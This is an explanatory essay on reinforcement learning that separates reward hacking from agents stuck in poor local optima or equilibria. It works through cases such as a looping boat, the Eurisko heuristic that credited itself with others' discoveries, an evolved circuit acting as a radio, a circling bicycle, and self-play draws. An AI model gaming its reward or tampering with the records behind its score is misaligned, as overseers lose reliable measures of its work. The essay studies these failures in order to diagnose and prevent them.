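# Reward hacking and locally stable but useless strategies in reinforcement learning

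## Two ways an agent can end up with a useless strategy

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. It has a long record of producing behaviour that nobody wanted, and Irpan (2018) describes two cases. In the game CoastRunners, a simulated racing boat learned to circle for bonus points instead of finishing the race, because circling earned more points. A simulated two-legged runner learned to flip onto its back and push itself along from there. Irpan thinks the runner earned less this way than it could have on its feet, but that training never got it to run upright.

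The two behaviors have different causes, though they look equally foolish to a spectator and people often give them the same name. A fix that works for the runner can make the boat's problem worse.

### Agents, rewards and equilibria

Researchers call the learner an agent and its rule for choosing actions a policy. For example, a commuter is an agent, and "take the bridge unless the radio reports a jam" is a policy. After each step the agent receives a number called the reward, which for the commuter might be the minutes saved that morning. The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of its rewards over time. Researchers usually discount this sum by multiplying each reward by a fixed factor slightly below one for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts for 0.99⁵⁰, or about three fifths, of its original value.

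The designer has an intended goal, which may not be written down. The agent trains on a proxy reward, a formula or program that stands in for that goal. Similarly, schools want pupils to learn and use marks as a proxy for learning.

A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, though a very different policy may score higher. Someone who types fast with two fingers is at a local optimum. Occasionally using a third finger only causes mistakes, and switching to ten means weeks of slower typing before they surpass their old speed.

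When several agents learn at once, the related idea is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing alone. Driving on the left in Britain is a strict equilibrium, because any driver who changes sides alone is worse off. In a weak equilibrium, some changes leave the agent who makes them no better or worse off. Suppose a committee of nine votes unanimously for a plan that all nine dislike. The plan would still pass if one member switched to "no", so no member gains or loses by switching alone, and the committee can keep passing the plan every year.

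Two training methods, self-play and neuroevolution, come up often below. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, or against other members of its population. Neuroevolution improves neural networks by mutation and selection. The experimenter makes many slightly altered copies of a network, gives each a fitness score, keeps the best and repeats. The fitness score serves the same purpose as the return, and it can be just as poor a measure of what the experimenter wanted.

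### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes reward hacking as a case where the designer writes down an objective with an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". For example, an office-cleaning robot may close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or make more messes if it is rewarded for each one it cleans up. Amodei and colleagues classify this as a fault in the objective that would do harm even if the agent learned perfectly from unlimited data. They distinguish it from accidents in which the objective is right but the learning goes wrong.

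*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) takes its title from the other common name for reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and give the everyday example of a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets the marks without learning the material. They too attribute the problem to the specification rather than the algorithm. They add that such a result is a good sign for someone who only wants to test a learning algorithm, because the algorithm found a way to score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) later formalised the idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, in terms of whether increasing the proxy return can ever lower the true return.

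When a sensible-looking proxy fails, it is often because it tracked the goal only as long as nobody was optimising it. This is Goodhart's law, which comes from economics: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. Ordinarily, a robot that uses more bleach has probably cleaned more of the office, so bleach consumption looks like a fair measure of work done. Once the robot's reward depends on bleach consumption, it can earn as much reward by pouring bleach down the drain as by mopping.

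*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine-learning research, describes a real example from NetHack, a game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. Agents win so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward given only for winning, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which also rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes down a level. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters there.

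### A goal, a loop and a discount

An invented example shows with arithmetic how the two failures differ. An agent stands at a crossroads. One path takes 50 steps to reach the goal, where the agent receives a reward of 100 and the episode ends. The other is a five-step loop that gives a reward of r each round and returns the agent to the crossroads, and the agent can repeat it without limit. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal, and the discount factor is 0.99.

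From the crossroads, the goal is worth

100 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60.5.

The loop pays r after 5 steps, again after 10, again after 15 and so on forever, which makes a geometric series:

r × (0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁵ + …) = r × 0.99⁵ / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 19.4 × r.

If r is 10, looping forever is worth about 194, more than three times as much as the goal. The agent faces the same choice with the same values each time it returns to the crossroads, so leaving never becomes the better choice. An agent that loops is doing as well as any agent could under the reward as written, so this is reward hacking. If r is 2, looping is worth about 39 and the goal is the better choice. An agent that loops is then stuck in a strategy that fails by both the written reward and the intended goal. The two options are worth the same when 19.4 × r equals 60.5, which happens at an r of about 3.1. A looping agent behaves the same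 way above and below that value.

When r is 2, an agent can get stuck looping because every small departure from the loop lowers its return, which makes looping a local optimum. The agent finds the loop early because the loop is short. If it later goes five steps along the other path and turns back, it earns nothing and delays all future loop rewards by ten steps, which cuts their value from 38.8 to 35.1. Going further before turning back loses more. The agent gains only by taking all fifty steps, and if it picks at random between two actions at each step, it will make fifty right choices in a row about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

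The discount matters as much as r does, since it is also part of the objective the designer wrote. With r still at 2 and a discount of 0.999, the loop is worth about 399 and the goal about 95, so the agent that looked stuck is behaving optimally. Looping is also optimal at a discount of 0.9, because the goal, fifty steps away, is then worth only about 0.5, against 2.9 for the loop. A case report that lists the rewards but omits the discount may not contain enough information to tell a hack from a stuck agent.

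### Two questions to ask of every case

The example suggests asking whether a reported useless strategy scores well on the written reward, and whether a better search would move the agent away from it. A hack scores well, and better search does not bring the agent back to the intended behaviour, though it may lead to a hack with a higher reward if there is a loop that gives 20. A stuck agent scores poorly, and better search would get it out.

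Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, in effect ran this test on a grid of 25 cells. The agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the opposite one, eight steps away. It loses 0.1 per step, and two pits end the episode with a penalty of 10. Jueng then changed the pit penalty to a reward of 5 and trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the return for each action in each cell. In all ten runs the agent learned to walk into a pit, and every training episode ended in one. The best policy, which can be calculated exactly on a grid this small, still went to the goal, for a return of 6.38 against about 4.0 for the pit. The agent didn't learn the goal's value because the pit was nearer and ended the episode before the agent could reach the goal. When the pit reward was 20, the best policy itself ended in the pit, with a return of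 16.86, and the agent found that policy in all ten runs. The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of 7.774. Jueng admits to first mistaking the result with a reward of 5 for reward hacking, and warns teachers against the same mistake.

Nobody can calculate the best policy for NetHack or for most physics simulators, so larger cases need a rougher test. Irpan says reward hacking implies a solution that earns more reward than the one the designer had in mind, so it is enough to know what the intended behaviour would have scored. A human player or a hand-written controller can often show that. By this test, the circling boat counts as reward hacking, but the runner on its back does not. The case of the NetHack agents that stayed on the early levels is unclear. They scored well, but the score also rewards going deeper, and a much stronger player might have earned more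 there.

Irpan also repeats a second-hand story about an agent that was supposed to navigate a room. Negative reward was plentiful, positive reward was hard to get, and walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty, so the agent learned to walk out at once. If some reachable route through the room had a return above zero, the agent was stuck. Otherwise, leaving was the best available policy and the reward was badly designed. The anecdote doesn't include enough detail to tell which was the case.

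With several learners, "a better search" can mean a better search by one player or by the whole group. In an equilibrium, no player can find a better strategy while the others keep theirs, however well it searches, but all of them might do better, or at least play a more interesting game, if they changed strategies together. The 2022 Monopoly agents that mortgaged everything and drew every game raise this difficulty, so we have to ask both whether a better search would help a single player and whether it would help the whole group.

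Many writers nonetheless use "reward hacking" loosely for both failures, and some definitions are broad enough to allow this. Dharna and colleagues define it as the discovery of "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward", which, read generously, could include the loop with r at 2. The 2018 list *Specification gaming examples in AI* is stricter and includes only behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Irpan thought that hacks were the exception and that poor local optima were much more common, but this was one practitioner's impression, not based on a count, and it predates reinforcement learning on language models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue".

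Reward hacks and locally stable but useless strategies need different fixes, so it matters which one an agent has found. For a hack, the designer has to change the task. Dharna and colleagues distinguish between a flawed reward, which needs rewriting, and an environment with a loophole, which needs a bug fix or an explicit rule, though they concede that the line between the two is fuzzy. Better search does not fix a hack and may make matters worse. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) provides experimental support for this, using nine combinations of an environment and a faulty reward. More capable agents, mostly ones with larger networks, tended to earn less true reward, and in four of the nine combinations the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold.

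A stuck agent needs better exploration, a different starting point or some help along the way. Irpan knew of no exploration method that worked consistently across environments. Changing the reward may not help. Setting r to 0 in the example removes the incentive to loop, but the agent still has to make fifty right choices before it earns anything. Logging real measures of the task separately from the training reward, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises, helps engineers tell a reward hack from a stuck agent during training. The agent is probably hacking the reward if the reward climbs but the real measures do not, and probably stuck if both level off low.

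The usual way to help the agent is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn, but this can replace one failure with the other. Suppose a marker ten steps down the path to the goal gives a reward of 2 each time the agent steps on it. An agent that chooses each move by coin toss will reach the marker about once in a thousand attempts, compared with once in 10¹⁵ for the goal. But from the marker, stepping off and on again forever is worth about 98.5, while walking on to the goal is worth about 67.

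## Early cases and the first theorem on safe reward shaping, 1983 to 2002

The marker on the path to the goal is a made-up example, but a learning program controlling a simulated bicycle fell into a similar trap in 1998. A year later, three researchers worked out which intermediate rewards a designer can always add safely. The oldest well-known cases of reward hacking are simpler and come from programs that did not use reinforcement learning.

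### A rule that claimed credit and creatures that fell over

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which he described in 1983, searched for useful ideas in fields such as mathematics and naval war games. It applied heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look at the extreme cases of any useful idea", and it could write new ones. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when the program's records credited it with a valuable discovery. One new heuristic soon had almost the highest worth possible. Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the records of valuable discoveries made by other heuristics.

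This heuristic was a hack because it scored very well and contributed nothing. Unlike the circling boat, which only collected points that the game offered, it changed the records behind the score. Lenat had trouble preventing this because Eurisko's rules could rewrite the program's code, including any safeguard he put there. He eventually moved a small part of the code where the rules could not change it.

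*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a four-minute film, showed simulated animals built from blocks that had evolved to swim, walk, jump and follow a target. Sims applied neuroevolution to several hundred creatures at a time, but their virtual genes described the body as well as the network that drove its muscles. Creatures on land were scored on speed, and some scored well by falling over. By the usual account, these creatures had first evolved to be very tall. Height helps because a ten-metre pole that topples with its foot in place moves its midpoint five metres sideways, without muscles or coordination.

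Falling works as a strategy only in a short test, because a creature can fall only once. Sims's tests lasted around ten seconds, so he prevented this by letting each creature collapse into a stable position before the test began. He also expected evolution to find any error in the simulated physics that provided free energy, and he called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator. The film's companion blooper reel shows some of the cheating he hadn't anticipated.

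### The oscillator that worked as a radio

Physical hardware offers even more loopholes, because nobody has to program them in. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. The target was 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers normally set the timing of such a circuit with a capacitor, but Layzell provided only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them.

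The computer built each candidate circuit on the board, waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle, and took 20 samples at intervals of 100 microseconds. The whole measurement therefore covered 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency. The fitness score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f was above 60 cycles per second,

and simply a otherwise.

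Here a is the average amplitude (the strength of the output), f is the average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings. The constant k depends on the measuring equipment. A steady output scores the full 25,000k on the second term at the target frequency, and 20,000k at 20,000 cycles. If the readings average 25,000 but range from 20,000 to 30,000, the ratio of lowest to highest reduces the term to about 16,700k. The threshold of 60 cycles stopped circuits from getting credit for the 50-cycle hum of the British mains.

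Layzell had added the amplitude term to reward any strong output, even noise. In earlier trials he had rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of actual oscillation, and evolution made no progress because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also had high fitness, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the printed circuit board as an aerial, and these signals stayed steady just long enough to pass the 2-millisecond test. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

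The radio was a hack that earned a high fitness score. A better search would not have removed the reward for amplifying noise, though a longer measurement might have exposed the unsteady frequency. Bird and Layzell, however, considered the radio the interesting result because they wanted to know how new sense organs evolve, and the circuit had acquired a sensor that nobody had specified. They argue that a simulation could hardly have produced it, because its programmer decides in advance which influences can reach the circuit.

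Even the successful oscillators depended on their surroundings, and some stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%.

### Why the bicycle rode in circles

Layzell's amplitude term is a form of reward shaping, since it rewarded amplitude, which was supposed to lead to oscillation. The best-known early failure of shaping in reinforcement learning involves a simulated bicycle built at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen.

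The agent first learned to balance on a bicycle, which needed no shaping. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), explains that the agent received information about the bicycle's tilt and handlebar position. At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. The only feedback was a punishment for falling. On average the agent fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds, at which point training stopped.

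In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) then also trained the agent to ride to a goal 1,000 metres away. The goal was much too far away to find by riding at random, so they rewarded the agent for riding towards it. They "did not punish it for driving away from it", as they explain in a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

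Suppose the reward was proportional to the distance gained, with no penalty for moving away from the goal. On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, the bicycle gets 100 metres closer to the goal during one half of each lap and 100 metres further away during the other. After ten laps, the agent has collected as much reward as it would for riding the full 1,000 metres to the goal, and it can collect more by continuing to circle.

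Under the same assumption, circling yields only about a third as much reward per metre as riding straight to the goal. Leaving aside any reward for arrival, circling has the higher return only if a reward at the end of the straight ride keeps more than about 68% of its value after discounting. With a steeper discount, an agent that circles is stuck in a strategy that is worse than riding straight, even under its own faulty reward. The circling alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent was exploiting its reward or stuck, though the literature usually presents the bicycle as a plain case of exploitation.

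Randløv and Alstrøm responded by making the reward depend on the angle between the bicycle's heading and the direction of the goal, with a penalty for pointing well away from it. Later work suggests that better learning methods would also have helped. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) reports that a single agent trained with newer algorithms learned to balance and reach the target without any shaping.

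### Shaping rewards that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policies unchanged, and their answer rests on a potential. A potential is a number Φ(s) that the designer assigns to each state s, where a state is a full description of the agent's situation. When the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives its ordinary reward plus

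F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The potential works like height on a hill. A walker gains height on the way up and loses it on the way down, and anyone who returns to the starting point has gained nothing overall.

The theorem is that every optimal policy under the shaped reward is also optimal under the original reward, and vice versa. To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

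[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels the matching term from the third, and so on. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below one, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

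The same holds for single decisions. Let Q*(s, a) be the best return available after taking action a in state s. Klassen shows that shaping changes this value to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtracted term doesn't depend on the action, so the best action stays the same. Nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal. If rewards are undiscounted, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state and that this state have a potential of zero.

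A cycle of three states shows the cancellation in numbers. Let the agent travel from A to B to C and back to A, with potentials of 0, 10 and 20 and a discount factor of 0.9. The shaping rewards are:

- A to B: 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9
- B to C: 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8
- C to A: 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20

For an agent that starts at A, the discounted rewards from one lap add up to 9 + 0.9 × 8 − 0.81 × 20 = 9 + 7.2 − 16.2 = 0. An agent that starts at B loses 2.71 on the first lap. Its total discounted loss is exactly 10, the potential of B, whether it circles forever or does anything else.

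The first bicycle reward, by contrast, was positive for progress and zero for going back. If the agent gets 10 for each of the first two steps and 0 for the third, each lap has a discounted total of 19. Even if the designer penalizes the return step, the agent still gains from each lap if the γ is left out. The rewards are then 10, 10 and −20, which sum to zero, but discounting shrinks the later penalty more than the earlier gains, so each lap totals 10 + 9 − 16.2 = 2.8.

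The same method fixes the problem with the marker on the path to the goal. If the marker has a potential of 2 and every other state has a potential of 0, stepping onto the marker gives a reward of 1.98 and stepping off gives a reward of −2. Starting from the marker, stepping off and on forever is then worth −2 instead of 98.5, while continuing to the goal is worth about 65.

### In what sense the form is necessary

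Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward does not have this form, then in some task adding it makes the agent prefer a policy that is worse by the original reward. For instance, suppose two routes lead from one state to another in the same number of steps, and the total shaping reward is 3 higher along the first. If the original reward is 1 higher along the second, adding the shaping reward makes the total 2 higher along the first, so the agent takes the worse route.

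The potential form is therefore necessary for a guarantee that covers every task. A designer who knows something about the task may be able to use other bonuses safely. If the second route is better by 100, a misplaced bonus of 3 does not change which route is best. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is always safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extended the result by working out, for each particular task, the full set of reward changes that preserve its optimal policies.

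### What potential-based shaping cannot do

The guarantee does not help when the original reward favors the wrong behavior. In the earlier crossroads example with a loop reward of 10, looping forever is worth 194 and going to the goal is worth 60.5. Giving the crossroads a potential of 30 lowers both values by 30, to 164 and 30.5. Looping is still worth 133.5 more, and no choice of potential can change that difference. A potential would not have helped Layzell with his radio either, as long as the score it was added to still rewarded amplified noise.

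The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the optimal policy. With a loop reward of 2, the five-step detour towards the goal and back cut the agent's return from 38.8 to 35.1. Potential-based shaping adds reward as the agent moves towards the goal and takes it away as the agent comes back. With a potential of 30 at the crossroads, the two returns become 8.8 and 5.1, so the detour still lowers the return by 3.7. Since shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, a policy that was a local optimum remains one.

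In neuroevolution, if the experimenter starts every trial in the same state and scores each network by its total return, potential-based shaping adds the same number to every score, so it provides no new information for choosing between networks.

Potential-based shaping can still help an agent that learns from each step. Q-learning, for example, updates its estimates after every move, so a bonus for the first step towards the goal can influence the next choice before the agent reaches the goal. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that such an agent makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial estimates already include the potential. The potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is. A good guess saves a lot of exploration, but the agent has to unlearn a bad one.

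### How designers used the result

The ideal potential for each state would be the best return available from it. An agent could then choose well by looking one step ahead, but a designer who already knew these values would have no need for learning. Ng and colleagues instead built potentials from rough estimates. In one experiment, an agent crossed a square grid from one corner to the other and received a reward of −1 for each step. Its moves succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. The researchers estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a cell eight steps away had a potential of −10. They also tried potentials half that size.

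In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential depended on how many flags the agent already had, so it rewarded each flag without making it worthwhile to collect the same one repeatedly. Potentials like these cut learning time substantially.

Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that were not derived from a potential function. Designers could now fix the circling bicycle by penalizing lost progress at the same rate as they rewarded gains. Some designers still used other kinds of shaping rewards, and StarCraft agents later learned a similar exploit involving shields.

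How much shaping speeds up learning is a separate problem from whether it is safe. Laud and DeJong (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, argued that some of what a designer knows does not fit into a fixed bonus, and used a simulated two-legged walker to test shaping that changed with experience. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) wrote that designers had so far relied on rules of thumb. They explained the benefit of shaping by a "reward horizon", roughly how far ahead an agent has to look before it can use the rewards to tell a good action from a bad one. On the fifty-step path to the goal, the horizon is fifty steps without shaping, but a potential that rises steadily along the path can reduce it to one step.

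*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared potential-based shaping with ordinary bonuses on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal improvement in learning speed. But the potential-based rewards were easier to tune because their exact size mattered much less.

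## Why learners get stuck and competitors settle for draws, 1998 to 2011 and after

Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, but it leaves every local optimum in place, so a stuck agent still needs another way to escape. How hard it is to leave a useless strategy depends on how well neighbouring strategies score and, when several agents learn together, on what the other agents are doing.

### Peaks and plateaus

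Most learning methods improve a policy through small changes. A gradient method estimates which small change to a network's weights would raise the return fastest, then makes that change. Neuroevolution tries random changes and keeps those that score best. Both methods can improve a policy only if a slightly different policy scores measurably higher.

A policy is on a peak when every neighbouring policy scores lower. The crossroads agent is on a peak when the loop reward is 2, because a short detour towards the goal lowers its return. A policy is on a plateau when its neighbours all score the same as it does. The agent is on a plateau when the loop reward is 0, because it gets no reward from either looping or a short detour.

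Some plateaus slope upwards, but too gently for the agent to detect. Suppose the agent takes the right step with probability p at each of the fifty steps to the goal, and ignore discounting. Its expected reward is 100 × p⁵⁰, which is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ when p is 0.5. A mutant with a p of 0.51 has an expected reward about 2.7 times as high. But if each gets a million attempts, both will almost certainly score zero, so selection won't favour the mutant. A gradient method has the same problem, because it estimates the slope from rewards the agent has received, and the agent hasn't received any.

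An agent on a plateau can drift without lowering its score and may eventually reach a place where the score starts to rise. This only works if the training method keeps changes that don't affect the score, and some methods discard them. An agent on a peak scores lower when it drifts, so training pulls it back. To escape, it has to accept a temporary loss, make a large jump or train on a different score.

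The same distinction applies to equilibria. In a strict equilibrium each player is on a peak, while a weak equilibrium has flat directions.

### Backgammon and the weakest method that worked

Self-play seems to offer a way around both problems, because the opponent improves along with the learner, so the learner keeps facing new challenges. The best early evidence was TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which learned from games against itself and became one of the best players in the world. It used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimated value of each position towards the estimated values of the positions that follow.

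In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) suspected that successful learning in backgammon owed more to the game than to the algorithm. They tested this with a crude method. They started with a champion network whose 3,980 weights were all zero, made a copy with small random changes, and played the two against each other. If the copy won more than half the games, it became the new champion.

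The networks improved quickly and then "sank into mediocrity", partly because a lucky novice could replace a good champion. Pollack and Blair therefore had the networks play pairs of games with the same dice rolls and the sides swapped. They also moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way towards a successful challenger's, and demanded more wins from challengers as training went on. By generation 100,000 the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a fairly strong program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences.

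When Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times with the same timetable for raising the standard, only one network was competitive. When they instead raised the standard in response to the challengers' success rate, all ten networks were competitive.

They also trained networks against fixed opponents. Progress against a weak opponent was fast but soon tapered off, while progress against a strong one was very slow at first because the learner almost never won. Training against the current champion worked better than either, since it kept the chance of winning near one half.

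Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, tested his 1992 networks directly against Pubeval and found them substantially stronger than Pollack and Blair's. He thought hill-climbing had probably missed nonlinear structure in the game. So the algorithm mattered more than Pollack and Blair had suggested, but their crude method still got surprisingly far, and they wanted to know why it usually failed in other games.

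### Mediocre stable states

In their explanation, Pollack and Blair treat learning itself as a game in which the champion is a student and the mutant is a teacher that looks for the student's weaknesses. The champion survives if the mutant finds none. The champion can therefore survive by playing better, but also by steering every game into a narrow range of positions where its weaknesses never come up.

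In chess or tic-tac-toe, the easy way to do this is to play for a draw. In a game without draws, two learners can take turns losing on purpose by making bad early moves. Pollack and Blair called such outcomes "mediocre stable states" and described them as equilibria of the learning game. Ficici and Pollack used the same phrase in the title of another 1998 paper. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites that paper for the danger of a stable equilibrium in which both sides stop innovating.

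Under Pollack and Blair's replacement rule, draws can halt learning. A mutant replaces the champion only if it wins more than half the games, so a champion that draws every game against its own mutants is never replaced, however badly it would do against other opponents. A rule that accepted ties would at least let the champion drift.

The problem does not show up in the training score either. If a draw counts as half a win, two players who always draw average 0.5 each, and so do two evenly matched experts. Self-play therefore needs an outside measure of skill, which is why Pollack and Blair tested their networks against Pubeval and against champions saved from earlier generations.

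Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, explain how the narrowing can reinforce itself. Suppose two players happen to reach closed, defensive positions a little more often than others. Both get practice in those positions, so both do better by steering towards them, and they get still less practice in open play. Blair and Pollack list four features of a task that seem to work against this:

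- Any position can lead to any other later on, so no single move can confine the rest of the game.
- Quantities such as speed and distance vary smoothly, so a skill can spread gradually from one situation to the next.
- Chance pushes the players into unfamiliar situations.
- The players can improve in several independent ways, instead of having to learn skills in a fixed order.

Backgammon has all of these except smoothness, and it doesn't allow draws. It is also difficult for players to take turns losing on purpose, because early mistakes rarely decide the result. Pollack and Blair checked this by taking positions from different stages of play and finishing each game 200 times with different dice. As long as the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other, a player's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%. They contrasted this with Monopoly, where players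 also roll dice but an early lead in property keeps growing.

Their account works better as a list of risks than as a rule for predicting failure. Chess and checkers allow draws and have no dice, yet Risi and Togelius (2014), in *Neuroevolution in Games*, describe a chess program that learned to play above master level solely by playing itself, and Blondie24, an evolved checkers player that reached human master level. Go has no dice either. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver of DeepMind on how the Go program AlphaGo Zero, during 40 days of self-play, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over many centuries, then replaced some of them with its own.

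### Tron players that left each other alone

Self-play failed in Tron, a video game in which two motorcycles leave walls behind them and the first rider to hit a wall loses. In *The Internet as a Virtual Ecology*, Funes, Sklar and colleagues (1997) found that robot players often evolved to ride in the tightest possible spirals, each staying as far from the other as it could. They called this "live and let live". A robot that only ever met spiralling opponents had little chance to learn to attack or defend itself.

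Funes and colleagues brought in outside opponents by putting the game on a website, where visitors played against a population of 100 robots. After each round of games, they replaced the ten worst robots with ten new ones from a separate self-play population, which trained partly against the robots that had done best against people.

The website recorded 22,494 games in two months. The robots' overall win rate rose from roughly 28% to 35%, but this understates their progress because the visitors were learning too. The robots won 67% of people's first games and 44% of their tenth. Funes and colleagues also counted only the first ten games of each regular visitor, and by that measure the robots' win rate rose from about 40% to nearly 64% over the two months. The data were noisy, and the visitors who came later may have differed from the early ones, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

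### Moving without getting anywhere

Competitors can also keep changing without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that mostly plays rock gives way to one that mostly plays paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each change improves performance against the current opponents. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguished this local progress from global progress, which also holds against new opponents. They wrote that earlier competitive experiments had shown no long-term global progress and had most often produced cycles in which similar strategies disappeared and returned.

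Replacing old opponents makes such cycles possible, because a learner then loses nothing by forgetting how to beat them. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) proposes a "Marker Gene Method" that gives learners a reference opponent that stays stable for a while but continues to improve. League training, which later StarCraft agents used, also has learners keep playing old opponents.

*Digital Red Queen* (2026) instead uses the changing objective. It is set in Core War, a game in which small programs share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. The programs start at random places and can rewrite their own code or their opponents', so the game has at least two of the features on Blair and Pollack's list, chance and a wide choice of ways to improve. Core War programs can also perform any computation, so in principle the competitors need never run out of new strategies.

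### Why a population hunts hare

A group can also settle on a poor equilibrium even though all its members would gain from a better one. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. If both choose stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who alone chooses stag gets 0.

If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p on average and hunting hare is worth 3. Hunting stag is therefore better only if p is above 0.75.

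If 70% of a large population hunts stag and members pair up at random, stag hunters average 2.8 and hare hunters get 3, so learning or selection favours hare. The share of stag hunters falls, which makes hunting stag even less worthwhile, and eventually everyone hunts hare. If the share is 80%, stag hunters average 3.2 and the population moves towards everyone hunting stag. If every starting share is equally likely, three in four populations end up hunting hare, the worse equilibrium.

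Two gradient learners have the same difficulty. If the first hunts stag with probability x and the second with probability y, the first gets 4xy + 3(1 − x) on average. As x rises, this average changes at a rate of 4y − 3. When both start at one half, the rate is −1, so each learner shifts towards hare, which makes hunting stag even less rewarding for the other.

Once both hunt hare, each is at a local peak, because a hunter who switches to stag alone gets 0 instead of 3. Small joint changes don't help either. If both hunt stag with the same probability x, each gets 4x² + 3(1 − x) on average. This falls from 3 when x is 0 to about 2.4 when x is 0.375, and only returns to 3 when x reaches 0.75, so the pair has to make a large change together to do better.

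Joint learning helps a pair that hasn't yet settled on an equilibrium. If both learners start with the same probability of hunting stag and follow the slope of their shared payoff, they reach the stag equilibrium whenever that probability is above 0.375, instead of 0.75.

### Relative overgeneralisation

However, sharing the reward is not always enough. Suppose two robots always receive the same reward, and each chooses action A, B or C. They get 4 if both choose A, 0 if only one does, and 3 if neither does.

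Early in training, each robot chooses at random. Action A then earns an average of (4 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 1.3, while B and C each earn (0 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 2. Both robots learn to avoid A, although choosing it together gives the best result. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation, in which a learner comes to prefer an action that works fairly well with many of its partner's actions over one that works best when the partner chooses the right action.

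One remedy is to judge each action by its best results instead of its average. Action A then has a value of 4 and beats the others. But this is risky when rewards vary by chance, because one lucky result can make a bad action look like the best.

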